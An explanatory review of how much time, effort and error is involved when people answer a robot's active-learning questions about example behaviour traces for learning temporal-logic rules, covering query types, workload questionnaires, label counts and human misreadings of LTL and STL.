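# The burden on people who answer a robot's questions about example behaviours

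## What the person is asked, and how the burden is measured

A robot can learn the rule for a task by showing a person examples of behaviour, such as a way of setting a table, and asking whether each one is acceptable. After each answer, the robot's program discards every rule that conflicts with it, makes up another example and asks again. Computer scientists call this active learning, because the program picks its own examples. They call the program the learner and the person the teacher. Many of these learners express the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, such as "every pickup is later followed by a delivery".

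Someone who knows how a job should be done, but could never write the temporal-logic formula for it, can still judge an example. The burden on that person includes the time, the mental and physical effort, the fatigue, and the strain of judging cases that could go either way. Very little of the temporal-logic literature measures this burden. Most of the evidence comes from studies of robots that learn numerical scores for behaviour, from interface studies and from general research on workload, so it must be applied to temporal logic with care.

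### Why a learner asks instead of only watching

A person can teach a robot by performing the task a few times, but the demonstrations may fit more than one rule. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) give an example in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, in which a person puts down a plate, then a bowl, and leaves a fork alone. This fits a strict rule: never place the fork, place the bowl at some point, and do not place the bowl until the plate is down. It also fits a looser rule without the condition about the plate. The demonstration does not show whether the order mattered or was only habit.

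Repeating the same demonstration can make the robot more confident in a restriction that the person may never have intended. When a stricter and a looser rule both fit, the method of Shah, Wadhwania and Shah gives the stricter one more weight, because the observed order is more likely under it. Each identical demonstration adds to that weight. In their simulations, a learner that learned only from demonstrations became confident in rules that matched the true one poorly, and they suggest this effect as a cause.

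Showing the bowl placed alone distinguishes the two rules, since the strict rule forbids it and the looser one allows it. Say the learner currently gives the strict rule a probability of 0.3 and the looser one 0.7. Plate then bowl is certainly acceptable, anything with the fork is certainly not, and the bowl alone is acceptable with probability 0.7. The learner is least certain about the bowl alone, so it performs that example and asks whether it is acceptable. A person would be unlikely to volunteer this example if it broke the rule because, as Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) point out in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, it is unnatural to demonstrate what not to do.

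### Traces and formulas

A trace is the record of one behaviour, as a sequence of events or states over time. In LTLf, the version of temporal logic for traces that end, each step of the trace lists what is true at that step. A formula either holds on the whole trace or does not. Four operators do most of the work:

- **Next** (X). "X deliver" holds at a step if another step follows and a delivery happens there.
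- **Eventually** (F). "F deliver" holds if a delivery happens now or at some later step. The "now" counts, which everyday English leaves open.
- **Always** (G). The condition holds at this step and at every later one.
- **Until** (U). "a U b" holds if b happens, now or later, and a is true at every step before that. If b never happens, the formula fails.

A candidate specification is a formula that fits every answer so far. A distinguishing trace is one that some candidate accepts and another rejects. Only distinguishing traces are worth asking a person about, because any other trace leaves the list of candidates unchanged.

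### The pickup-and-delivery example

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, follow one run of such a learner for a mobile robot that picks up objects and delivers them. The rule the user has in mind is

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)).

Whenever a pickup occurs, a delivery follows, and no other pickup happens from the next step until that delivery.

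The learner starts from two labels. The user accepts the trace *pickup, deliver* and rejects a one-step trace in which the pickup and the delivery happen at the same time. The rejection rules out the simplest guess, G(pickup → F deliver), which the rejected trace satisfies because F ("eventually") includes the present step.

Later in the run the working hypothesis is G(pickup → F X deliver), which requires a delivery at some strictly later step than each pickup but allows further pickups before it. The learner compares this hypothesis with a rival, which is the true rule, and finds a short trace on which they disagree, *pickup, pickup, deliver*. The hypothesis accepts the trace because a delivery comes after both pickups, while the rival rejects it because the second pickup falls between the first pickup and the delivery. The user also rejects it, so the learner discards the hypothesis and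 every other candidate that accepts the trace, including ones it never compared, and adopts the rival as its new hypothesis. If the user had accepted the trace, the learner would have discarded the rival instead. When no trace separates two formulas, they mean the same thing, so the learner drops one without asking.

After the rejection, all three labels described so far still fit a stricter formula, G(pickup → X deliver), which requires delivery at the next step. Another trace, such as *pickup*, an idle step, *deliver*, is needed to distinguish it from the true rule. The whole run took 16 labels and one verbal hint.

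The "user" in that run was a simulated teacher, a program that has the formula and answers without error or effort. Unlike the program, a person looking at *pickup, pickup, deliver* has to work out whether the robot handed over both objects at once or left one behind, because the event names don't specify this. A simultaneous pickup and delivery is hard to picture at all. When the learner may use any sequence of events, its search can even return the empty trace, and the person is then in effect asked whether doing nothing satisfies the rule. Roy and Huang can restrict the questions to traces that are possible in a given environment, which removes the physically absurd ones. They leave a study with human users to future work.

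### The kinds of question

A **membership label** is a yes-or-no answer to whether one trace satisfies the intended rule. Roy and Huang define it as a function that returns 1 or 0. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah ask people to assess whether a robot's performance was acceptable, and Cakmak and Thomaz had a humanoid robot tip a cereal box and ask, in effect, "can I pour cereal like this?" Each of these takes one trace and returns one bit, but people may not treat them as the same question. Someone asked "Does this satisfy your rule?" has to check the trace against the rule, while someone asked "Is this acceptable?" may judge it overall, and so might fail a clumsy but legal performance or pass a harmless breach. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah did not vary the wording, and their method treats the person's assessments as perfect, so any difference between the two readings would affect the learned formula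 unnoticed. A "no" also rejects the whole trace, even when only one moment in it was wrong.

A **preference query** shows two traces and asks which is better. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) allows four answers: the first, the second, equal, or incomparable. The paper assumes that a trace that breaks the rule never ranks above one that keeps it, so a preference for A over B eliminates only the candidates that accept B and reject A. "Equal" eliminates any candidate that treats the two differently, and "incomparable" eliminates nothing. In the pickup example, if the person prefers *pickup, deliver* to *pickup, pickup, deliver*, neither formula is eliminated, because the hypothesis accepts both traces and the true rule accepts only the better one. The plain rejection of *pickup, pickup, deliver* did eliminate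 the hypothesis.

In a **demonstration request**, the person produces the trace by steering or guiding the robot, or by performing the task. Cakmak and Thomaz's robot held a salt shaker in an unusual position and asked the person to show it how to add salt from there. The robot chooses only the starting point, so the demonstration may not distinguish between the candidates at all.

In an **equivalence query**, the person sees the whole formula and must either confirm it or supply a trace that shows it is wrong. Textbook algorithms rely on these queries. Roy and Huang leave them out because, they argue, a non-expert cannot be expected to judge whether a formula captures an intention exactly. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that practitioners usually use sampled tests instead.

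In a **verbal question**, the robot asks about the rule in words. Cakmak and Thomaz call theirs feature queries, and one example is whether the bottle must keep its orientation at the start of a pour. In Roy and Huang's two-level version, the learner first asks something like "Is something required missing?", which the person answers with yes, no or unsure. After a yes, it asks which event is missing and when the task requires it. Verbal questions can also be combined with the other kinds. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) adds feature questions to comparisons. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot names the feature it is uncertain about and then requests a demonstration that concentrates on it.

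### Time

Three stretches of time make up a query. Viewing time is how long the person spends taking in the trace. Decision time runs from the end of the trace to the answer. Waiting time passes while the learner computes its next question or the robot moves into position. Papers that report a single "response time" often leave it unclear which stretches they counted, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Cakmak and Thomaz kept the robot's asking time apart from the person's answering time:

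| Kind of question | Robot asks (seconds) | Person answers (seconds) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.11 | 3.31 | 17.42 |
| Demonstration | 7.36 | 24.07 | 31.43 |
| Verbal (feature) | 9.56 | 7.17 | 16.73 |

People take less than half as long to give a label as to answer a verbal question. The total time is the same for both, because a label requires a complete performance first. A person standing next to the robot spends that total time, not just the time it takes to answer.

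How soon a person can judge a behaviour also depends on the rule. They can reject it as soon as a forbidden event happens, but they can't tell that a delivery is missing until the end. In the table-setting study of Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, the experimenters recorded a label only once the robot had finished, so a participant who had decided at the second object still had to watch through the fifth. Timing the response from the end of the trace would make that person's decision look instantaneous.

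Experiments with simulated teachers don't measure the burden of waiting while the learner computes. Roy and Huang's learner needed about 8 seconds of computing per run for formulas with seven symbols, and about 70 seconds when they raised the limit on formula length by one, but no person had to wait through those runs.

Decision time is hard to interpret even when it is measured cleanly. People may answer quickly because the question is easy or because they are careless, and slowly because the judgement is hard or the question is badly put. In Cakmak and Thomaz's experiment, several people did not understand the robot's verbal questions, and an experimenter had to repeat them. Excluding those cases reduced the average answer time from 7.17 to 4.07 seconds.

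Algorithm papers mostly measure burden by counting questions, not by timing people. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define the burden as *a* times the number of membership labels plus *b* times the number of preferences, with *a* and *b* constant over time. They chose the values of *a* and *b* rather than measuring them in people. Their formula treats the fiftieth question as no more of a burden than the first, and a confusing trace as no more of a burden than an obvious one.

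### Workload questionnaires

The standard instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland derived it from ratings of ten workload factors across 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation. NASA still distributes it on paper and as an app. Three of its six scales cover the demands of the task (mental demand, physical demand and temporal demand, or time pressure), and the other three cover how the person copes (performance, effort and frustration).

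The person rates each scale from 0 to 100. In the full version, they also see all 15 pairs of scales and pick the scale in each pair that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, and the overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. The common "raw" version skips the pairs and takes the plain average of the ratings.

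The raw and weighted versions can give quite different scores. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) had seven people complete the full version after reading a chart. Their ratings averaged 51.81 raw and 65.29 weighted. Seven people are far too few to show which version is better, but a gap of 13 points from scoring alone is a reason not to compare totals across papers that scored differently. In the weighted version, each scale appears in five pairs, so a person who chooses consistently always produces the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The top scale gets a third of the total weight and the bottom scale gets none, even if the person finds them all about equally important. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues object to this in *Weight watchers*, and also to the lack of any way to record a tie.

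For questions about traces, the subscales are more useful than the total. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compares preference queries with earlier data on demonstrations in which people moved the robot's arm by hand. Physical demand was 3.8 for the queries and 31.7 for the demonstrations, and there was no evidence that the queries caused higher cognitive workload. Because the raw total averages the subscales, a 28-point difference on one of them changes the total by less than five points.

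It is doubtful that the scales pick up the smaller differences between one screen-based question and another. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveys 550 studies and calls the tool reliably sensitive to the manipulations that matter. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, disagree, at least for human-computer interaction. They found that researchers do not agree on what mental workload is. In their own experiment, the questionnaire's scores showed little sign of matching those from a rival workload scale or of reflecting differences that interface researchers care about. Labelling traces on a screen is more like their setting than like a cockpit, so when a study finds "no difference in workload" between two ways of asking, the questionnaire may have missed a real difference. A related problem is that scores can be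 low overall. *Robots That Know What to Ask* reports this and suggests that the absence of time pressure and performance feedback may explain it.

Filling in the burden questionnaire, NASA-TLX, adds to the burden. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's participants took a median of 81 seconds to complete the raw version and 156 to complete the full one, and their median frustration with the questionnaire was 40 and 70, respectively. Some were probably confused by the performance scale, which runs from good to poor while the others run from low to high. A label takes about three seconds to give, so a minute of rating after each one would be impractical. Experimenters therefore hand out NASA-TLX after a block of questions or a whole session, and they can't tell from the score which trace caused the difficulty.

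### Ratings, errors and people who leave

A single ease rating is quick enough to collect after every query, and it shows which queries were difficult. Cakmak and Thomaz used a seven-point scale, but they did not trust it to compare kinds of question asked one after another, so they added a forced ranking at the end. An ease rating also does not measure the quality of the answer. One of their participants gave the robot an easy but misleading yes, then noted on the questionnaire that this would work only with a full box of cereal.

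Researchers who write their own items also risk grouping questions that don't measure the same thing. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of a household robot that asks about people's belongings, included three items on the burden of reconstructing context. Their internal consistency was 0.28, on a coefficient that approaches 1 when answers to the items vary together. A customary minimum is 0.7, so the three items probably didn't measure a single thing. It is safer to ask about each difficulty separately. *FARPLS* (2024), in which people compared 115 pairs of robot movements, has separate questions about mental challenge, confidence and the feeling of having overlooked a detail.

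To measure accuracy, the experimenter needs to know the right answers, and so normally gives the person a rule to apply. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah told their participants how the table should look. Checking a performance against instructions is probably easier than judging it against one's own half-formed wishes, so accuracy under an assigned rule is best read as an upper estimate. Their study is one of the few to ask real people accept-or-reject questions to learn temporal logic formulas. It reports how closely the learned formulas matched the assigned rule, but not workload, ease or response times.

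When the rule is the person's own, the experimenter falls back on checking whether the answers are consistent. The experimenter can repeat a trace to see whether the label changes, or look for cycles in the preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' algorithm can detect. A person who misreads the display the same way every time will pass these checks, while one who changes a label may have been careless or may have worked out what they wanted in the meantime. Repeating traces also adds questions, since a learner that treats every label as correct would not otherwise show the same trace twice.

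Some people stop before the end. Of the 34 responses to Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's unpaid online survey, 14 were incomplete. With a robot in the room, a milder form of this is to ignore a question, which Cakmak and Thomaz say people do particularly when they think it is a bad one. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (2010), Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz had already studied compliance with a robot's queries. Dropout is the only measure here that records what people do about a burden, but it rarely comes with a reason. It also distorts the other measures, because the people who found the questions intolerable are missing from the workload averages. In a laboratory, hardly anyone walks out, since an experimenter is watching and payment comes at the end.

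## How many traces a learner asks about

Roy and Huang's learner, which was used in the pickup-and-delivery run, asks for about 16 labels to identify a typical rule, and 60 more if the user wants a statistical check of the result. Both numbers assume a simulated teacher, so estimating the burden on a person requires guessing how long each answer takes. Another learner, LtlTalk, asks for only two or three judgements, but it first needs a demonstration and a sentence, and it misses more rules.

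### From ten labels to one formula

The learner begins by asking the user to label ten traces. If any sequence of events may occur, the learner draws the traces at random, with one to six steps each. Roy and Huang call such traces free. If the robot works in a particular environment, such as a simulated office, it takes random actions there and the learner records what happens.

The learner then lists every formula that agrees with the labels, up to a set size. Size is the number of symbols, counting a negated event as one, so the pickup-and-delivery rule G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)) has size 7. The learner starts with small formulas and moves up a size only after it has run out of questions about the smaller ones. The smallest formula that fits becomes the working hypothesis.

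The learner tries very short traces first to separate the hypothesis from a rival. Each of three kinds of event may or may not happen at a given step, so there are eight possible steps and 4,681 traces of up to four steps. The learner keeps all of these traces in a pool and scans it from the shortest up. Most comparisons end within this pool.

When the pool contains no distinguishing trace, the learner builds longer traces one step at a time, working out after each step what each formula still requires of the rest. Take "a U b" and "F b". After a first step in which neither a nor b is true, "a U b" can no longer hold, because it requires a to be true until b is, but "F b" still holds if b is true at any later step. Adding a second step in which b is true therefore gives a trace that satisfies "F b" but not "a U b". The search ends with either a shortest distinguishing trace or a proof that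 the two formulas mean the same thing.

Each label starts a new round. Under the exhaustive rule, the learner stops asking questions only when no remaining candidate differs from the hypothesis on any trace. Under a more limited rule, the learner compares the hypothesis with only the three top-ranked candidates in each round and stops if none of them leads to a question.

If every answer is correct and the true rule is within the size limit, the exhaustive rule always ends with the true rule or an equivalent one. The proven limit on the number of questions is too high to be a useful forecast, because it allows nearly one question for every distinct rule on the list, which can contain millions of formulas.

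### Counts with a simulated teacher

Roy and Huang tested 20 rules on free traces and 16 in environments (an office, a taxi and two grids with a locked door), with five runs for each rule. The exhaustive rule succeeded in all 180 runs. It took 16.2 labels on average on free traces, with a range of 10 to 32, and 12.5 in environments, with a range of 5 to 21. Both averages include the initial labels, and both grow with the size of the formula:

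| Size of the true formula | Labels on free traces (range) | Labels in environments (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6 (10–13) | 8.7 (5–11) |
| 3 | 11.4 (10–13) | 10.5 (7–13) |
| 5 | 15.7 (10–20) | 14.0 (9–21) |
| 6 | 18.6 (14–22) | 18.4 (17–19) |
| 7 | 20.9 (13–32) | not tested |

The environment figure for size 6 comes from a single rule. The minimum of five labels is also odd, because the learner starts with ten random rollouts. Some of those rollouts probably produced identical traces, which counted only once. If so, subtracting ten from the environment totals understates how many questions the learner asked after the rollouts.

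The learner needed about 21 labels for a size-7 formula, close to the number perfect halving would take. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the candidates, and those runs generated 3.9 million formulas on average, so perfect halving would take about 22 answers (2²² is about 4.2 million). Many of the formulas are rewordings of one another, so the true minimum is lower. Still, a learner with no prior expectations about the rule probably can't get down to a handful of questions, however it picks them. Changing the order in which the learner considered rival formulas changed the average by at most 3%.

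More than half of the labels on free traces go to the random initial sample, but shrinking that sample may not reduce the total. The pickup-and-delivery run started from two labels and still needed 20 in total without a verbal hint, about the same as the average for its size. This is weak evidence because it comes from one run with only two kinds of event.

Stopping early saves the user too few answers to justify the true rules the learner misses. In environments, with rivals in their default order, the three-rival stopping rule reduced the number of labels used from 12.5 to 8.7, but the learner found the true rule in only 40 of 80 runs instead of all 80.

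When the learner used correct verbal hints to narrow its list, it needed 10% fewer labels on free traces (14.6 instead of 16.2) and 16% fewer in environments (10.5 instead of 12.5). This saves about two labels, but the totals exclude the hint questions, so the person may gain little. When the learner used wrong hints in the same way, it lost the true rule in 26 of 100 free runs and 37 of 80 environment runs.

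All these counts also depend on how Roy and Huang set the size limit, which was one more than the size of the true formula. This helps the learner, but a user who can't write the formula has no way of knowing its size.

### The price of a final check

Because the size limit may be too low, and because people mislabel traces, a user might want some assurance about the final formula. The usual method is to label fresh random traces and see whether the formula agrees. Suppose the formula is wrong on more than a fraction ε of traces. Each random trace then misses the error with probability below 1 − ε, and P independent traces all miss it with probability below (1 − ε)^P, which is at most e^(−εP). Setting that equal to δ, the risk the user will accept, gives

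ε = ln(1/δ)/P.

If P random traces all agree with the formula, the user can conclude, with confidence 1 − δ, that its error is at most ln(1/δ)/P. For an error of at most 5% and a risk δ of 5%, P = ln(20)/0.05 ≈ 59.9, or 60 labels. The check ends early only when a trace contradicts the formula, so a correct formula always requires all 60.

Roy and Huang ran this check on the results of the three-rival rule, which included many wrong formulas. On free traces, 60 labels exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In environments, 60 labels exposed 3 of 135, and 300 labels exposed only 21.

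The wrong formulas that passed the check disagreed with the true rule on at most 0.2% of random rollouts, far below the check's 5% bound. By the same calculation, catching an error of 0.2% with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 labels. But a robot that plans its actions to satisfy a formula does not act at random and may go straight to the rare cases in which the formula is wrong, so a low error rate on random rollouts gives little assurance about how the robot will behave.

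Program synthesis, where software writes a program from examples, has a similar weakness. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested three earlier tools that stop asking once the remaining programs agree on a fixed set of inputs. Even with an error-free simulated user, the tools returned a wrong program for between 14% and 24% of tasks, mostly because the fixed inputs did not reveal how it differed from the right one. For the person's sake, it seems better to ask for labels on traces that the learner has searched for. In Roy and Huang's environments, about four extra targeted questions per run recovered every rule, while 300 random ones missed most of the errors.

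### From labels to minutes

If a person takes 25 seconds to watch and label each trace, 16 labels take about 7 minutes. The 60-label check brings the total to 76 labels and about 32 minutes.

Nobody has timed people answering this learner's questions, so the 25 seconds is based on related studies. In Cakmak and Thomaz's experiment, a robot's short performance and the person's label together took about 17 seconds. Barnaby and colleagues timed 18 computer science students as they answered questions by giving the correct output for an example input. The students averaged 21.2 seconds per question for image search, 38.6 for image editing, 70.5 for nested data files and 98.8 for tables, with an overall average of 55.9. Image search is the closest match to accepting or rejecting a trace, since the program only selects which images to keep. The table questions involved typing out whole tables, which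 labelling a trace doesn't require.

| Labels | At 17 seconds | At 25 seconds | At 56 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (average on free traces) | 5 min | 7 min | 15 min |
| 32 (longest run on free traces) | 9 min | 13 min | 30 min |
| 76 (average plus the final check) | 22 min | 32 min | 71 min |

At any of these speeds, finding the rule takes a tolerable amount of work for a task the robot will do every day, but the final check makes the session long. The multiplication is also only accurate if people give the last label as quickly as the first, which is unlikely once they tire.

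### LtlTalk and its short list

LtlTalk users answer questions about far fewer traces because they give the system more information before the first question. Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, built it for a simulated robot that moves around a grid of wet and dry tiles and picks up coloured shapes. The user types a command, such as "take one red item from (7,4)", and steers the robot through one example.

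LtlTalk uses that single example to infer others that the user would reject. It assumes that people stop as soon as the task is complete, so every shorter version of the example must fail. It also assumes that they do nothing unnecessary, so if the user picked up two items, picking up one would not have been enough. It then looks for five formulas of size 4 or less that fit all these examples, preferring short ones that share words or synonyms with the command.

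For the red item, the candidates include picking one red item, one item of any colour, every red item, and every red item after crossing a wet tile. LtlTalk shows the robot picking a green triangle at (7,4). The user rejects this, which rules out picking an item of any colour. LtlTalk then shows the robot staying on dry tiles and taking one of two red items. The user accepts, which leaves only the intended rule of picking one red item.

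Across ten tasks, LtlTalk needed 2.4 judgements on average, and at most 3.4 for any one task. The user waited an average of 9.6 seconds per task, with a maximum of 19.1. At 25 seconds per judgement, judging and waiting together take little more than a minute per task on average. The user also spends time typing the command and steering the example, which the evaluation did not measure.

These numbers do not come from a user study, as Gavran and colleagues report no participants. They wrote the ten tasks and the correct formula for each, ran every task five times, and do not state who or what gave the verdicts. Presumably the verdicts followed from the known formulas and were always right, as a simulated teacher's would be. The results fit that reading, because LtlTalk ended with the correct formula in 38 of 50 runs, and the correct formula was among the five initial candidates in the same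 number of runs.

All the losses happened before the first question, so no answer from the user could have repaired them. Ten of the 12 failures came from two errands, "get one item from (1,2) and one from (3,1)" and "get one green and one blue item from (7,4)". Their formulas have size 5, one over the limit. LtlTalk still asked two or three questions about each and settled on a wrong formula, so the user can't tell from a short session whether it worked. With a higher limit, it recovered the second errand but not the first, for which it returned a rule that required the two pickups in order because the example happened to show them in that order.

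The short list works only because LtlTalk uses language hints from the command. Without them, it missed the target in 41 of 50 runs. The assumption that people stop when the task is complete matters nearly as much, since dropping it left only 16 successes. This assumption also limits what LtlTalk can learn, because it suits tasks the robot can finish but not standing rules such as "never enter the storeroom".

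Roy and Huang's learner handles standing rules and keeps every candidate up to its size limit, but it needs a dozen or so more labels to do this. Which learner suits a user better depends on whether they can describe the task in words close to the robot's vocabulary.

### Longer traces, possible traces and waiting

Counting questions gives a two-step trace the same weight as a 25-step trace. On free traces, most of the distinguishing traces in Roy and Huang's experiments have four steps or fewer. In environments, the robot has to travel between the events that matter, and the learner searches up to 30 actions ahead. Some of the rules compared there can be told apart only by traces of 14 to 26 steps. If a person watches one step per second, a four-step trace takes 4 seconds and a 26-step trace takes 26, so 12 labels in an environment could easily take longer than 16 on free traces.

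The shortest trace may not be the easiest to judge. LtlTalk minimises both the length of the trace and the number of facts about the starting scene. This is meant to make the user's decision effortless, but Gavran and colleagues did not test whether it does.

Restricting the questions to traces the robot can produce reduces their number, because some formulas no longer need to be told apart. In the simulated taxi, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually have the passenger aboard and then deliver" are equivalent, since the taxi must pick up the passenger before delivering them. When traces were restricted to those possible in an environment, the exhaustive rule discarded about 300 equivalent competing formulas per run without asking a question, compared with 12 to 20 when traces were unrestricted.

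The saving may not last if the robot moves to another building. In 50 of the 80 environment runs, the learner returned a formula written differently from the true one. Some of these formulas, like the taxi pair, match the true rule only in that environment, so the learner would need to ask more questions elsewhere. LtlTalk avoids part of this problem by generating a new scene for each question. For example, it can replace the red item with a green triangle, which a learner tied to one fixed layout cannot do.

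Computing time mostly adds little to the burden. Barnaby and colleagues cite 10 seconds as the longest wait between questions that people accept while staying engaged, and Roy and Huang's learner averaged 1.8 seconds for a whole run on free traces. But the time is probably uneven, because the learner lists larger formulas only after finishing with the smaller ones, and the list grows about sevenfold with each extra symbol. A person would likely answer most questions with no delay and then have one long wait near the end. With a size limit of 9, where a run took 70 seconds, that wait would be far longer than 10 seconds.

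LtlTalk users wait mostly before the first question, while the tool prepares the candidates. After that, each distinguishing example takes less than a second. Gavran and colleagues also tried preparing the examples in advance, so that users would never wait between questions. This raised the initial wait to 70 seconds on average, and ten attempts ran out of time.

### Counts from other recent learners

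Some newer systems reduce the number of questions a person must answer by sending the easy ones elsewhere. *CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) learns rules for a Minecraft agent as finite automata, small state machines that accept or reject a sequence of events. A language model answers the membership queries from the user's written instruction, and a person supplies only counterexamples, traces on which the current automaton is wrong. The rule "sleep at night" took eight counterexamples, "mine only at night" took five, and "stay in the windswept forest" took four.

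These numbers are lower than 16, but each answer takes more work. To supply a counterexample, the person has to notice that the learned rule is wrong and point to a trace that shows it. Roy and Huang set out to avoid this half of an equivalence query. Chen and colleagues also warn that a wrong counterexample can lead the learner to the wrong rule. Even the forest rule, whose automaton has two states, needed four corrections.

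In program synthesis, choosing questions instead of asking them at random has reduced the number needed. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) describes SmartLabel, a tool that picks the question whose least helpful answer would still eliminate the most programs. SmartLabel took 4.9 rounds on average to separate 1,514 candidate programs, while random questions took 93.9. Five yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 32 alternatives, so many of the programs must have been equivalent, or the answers must have carried more information than a yes or no, or both. The 4.9 figure therefore does not carry over to membership labels, though the gap between chosen and random questions is more likely to. At 25 seconds per question, the chosen questions would take about 2 minutes and the random ones about 39.

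## How accurately people judge, and what a wrong label does

A learner that identifies a rule from 16 labels needs all 16 to be right. Roy and Huang's learner deletes every formula that disagrees with a label and adds new ones only if they fit all the labels so far, so one wrong label can permanently exclude the true rule. Nobody seems to have measured how often people mislabel traces when judging them against their own rule. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people compare a trace, or a whole specification, with a formula that someone else wrote.

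### Two different tasks

Someone who labels traces for a learner never sees a formula. When shown *pickup, pickup, deliver*, they have to work out what the robot did, recall what they want from it, and decide whether this case is acceptable. In most experiments on temporal logic, participants have to interpret a formula before they can check anything against it. Some of their errors come from misreading the notation, and people who label traces can't make those errors.

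Judging against one's own wishes is hard in a different way, because the wishes may not cover the case. A person who wants every pickup followed by a delivery may never have thought about two pickups in a row. Their label can't be checked against an independent correct answer, so it is wrong only if they would take it back after thinking longer or watching the robot act on it.

In some experiments, participants must say whether every behaviour that a formula allows would be acceptable, which is close to an equivalence query. This is much harder than labelling one trace, since a single bad behaviour among thousands makes the right answer "no".

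### Judging one trace against a written formula

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues at Brown University gave people a formula and a short trace and asked whether the trace satisfied the formula. Each trace listed which of three coloured lights were on at each of five steps. The last step repeated forever, because the surveys used LTL, the original temporal logic, in which traces never end. A later round replaced the lights with the engine, door and headlight of a locomotive. The study collected 728 yes-or-no answers: nine each from 57 students on a logic course, four each from 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and nine each from 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

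Greenman, Prasad and colleagues then surveyed five more groups for *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Three of the groups answered questions about LTLf, which is a better fit for robots because robot traces end.

| Group | Study | Logic | Judgements | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | Original | LTL | 513 | 12% |
| Researchers, 2021 | Original | LTL | 116 | 3% |
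| Logic students thinking aloud, 2022 | Original | LTL | 99 | 14% |
| Engineering students, textbook only, 2022 | Follow-up | LTL | 279 | 27% |
| The same course after a lecture, 2022 | Follow-up | LTL | 216 | 20% |
| Computer science students, 2023 | Follow-up | LTLf | 108 | 2% |
| Computer science students, 2024 | Follow-up | LTLf | 108 | 3% |
| Attendees of an LTLf symposium, 2023 | Follow-up | LTLf | 72 | 8% |

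The rates for the original study count only errors that the researchers could classify, so they may be slightly low. The surveys used different questions, so the table isn't a ranking of the groups. The symposium's 8% error rate comes from only six wrong answers. The computer science students who did well had just had lectures on both logics and a homework exercise on LTL.

The same people did worse on every other kind of question than on judging traces. The 57 logic students got 23% of their translations from formulas into English wrong, and 47% of those from English into formulas. At the symposium, a third of the formulas people wrote were wrong. In the follow-up, judging traces was the easiest kind of question for all five groups. This is a good reason to ask for labels, even from people who could write a formula.

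Nearly half of the classified trace errors in the original study (40 of 82) were about "until". The formula "a U b" requires b to happen at some point, but many people accepted traces in which a stayed true forever and b never happened. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud showed this misunderstanding. In 11 cases people made the opposite kind of error by assuming that a had to stop once b began. In 14 others they treated a condition on the first step as if it could hold at any later step.

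People also make mistakes about the end of a trace in LTLf. Five of the 11 errors in the three LTLf groups were about how many steps a formula needs. For example, "X deliver" is false at the last step of a trace because no step follows.

An average of 12% therefore mixes many easy questions with a kind of case that half of the students got wrong. A learner that looks for distinguishing traces will seek out these cases. To tell "a U b" from the weaker reading that many students had in mind, it must show a trace in which b never happens. People probably misjudge distinguishing traces more often than traces drawn at random.

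### Judging a whole specification

Computer scientists often describe temporal logic as readable by humans. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, reviewed 25 papers that made this kind of claim and found none in which anyone other than the authors had tried to interpret the formulas. They then tested whether people could interpret formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), a version for measured quantities such as position, whose operators can have time limits.

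The 62 participants included members of the public and a smaller number of people who knew formal logic. Each saw 30 cases drawn from a set of 60. Each case had a starting position in a simple capture-the-flag game on a grid, and a specification that constrained the blue team's movements. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win the game for blue. They could answer that the specification was valid, invalid because no plan could meet it, or invalid because some plan that met it would lose.

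Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33% on average, and answering "valid" every time would give about 50%, since half of the 60 cases were valid.

Participants answered "valid" more often than "invalid", even when that was wrong because the specification allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Knowing formal methods helped only modestly.

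Confidence was almost useless as a guide to accuracy. Participants felt only 0.09 standard deviations more confident when they were right. The 13 who knew formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

The researchers showed each specification as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree, and found no significant effect of the format on accuracy, though participants preferred the text. Much of the difficulty probably lies in thinking through all the plans that a specification allows, because the English version should have helped if the notation were the main obstacle.

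Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether people do better when they have to work through examples. They gave 55 people ten cases each in a similar game, where the blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps and avoid the red players. This time, participants chose between two answers, valid or invalid.

One group just answered. To answer "valid", people in the other two groups first had to draw three trajectories that obeyed the specification and won; to answer "invalid", they had to draw one that obeyed it and lost. For one of these two groups, a program checked each trajectory and rejected any that broke the specification.

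| Condition | Correct | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Build trajectories, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Build trajectories, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

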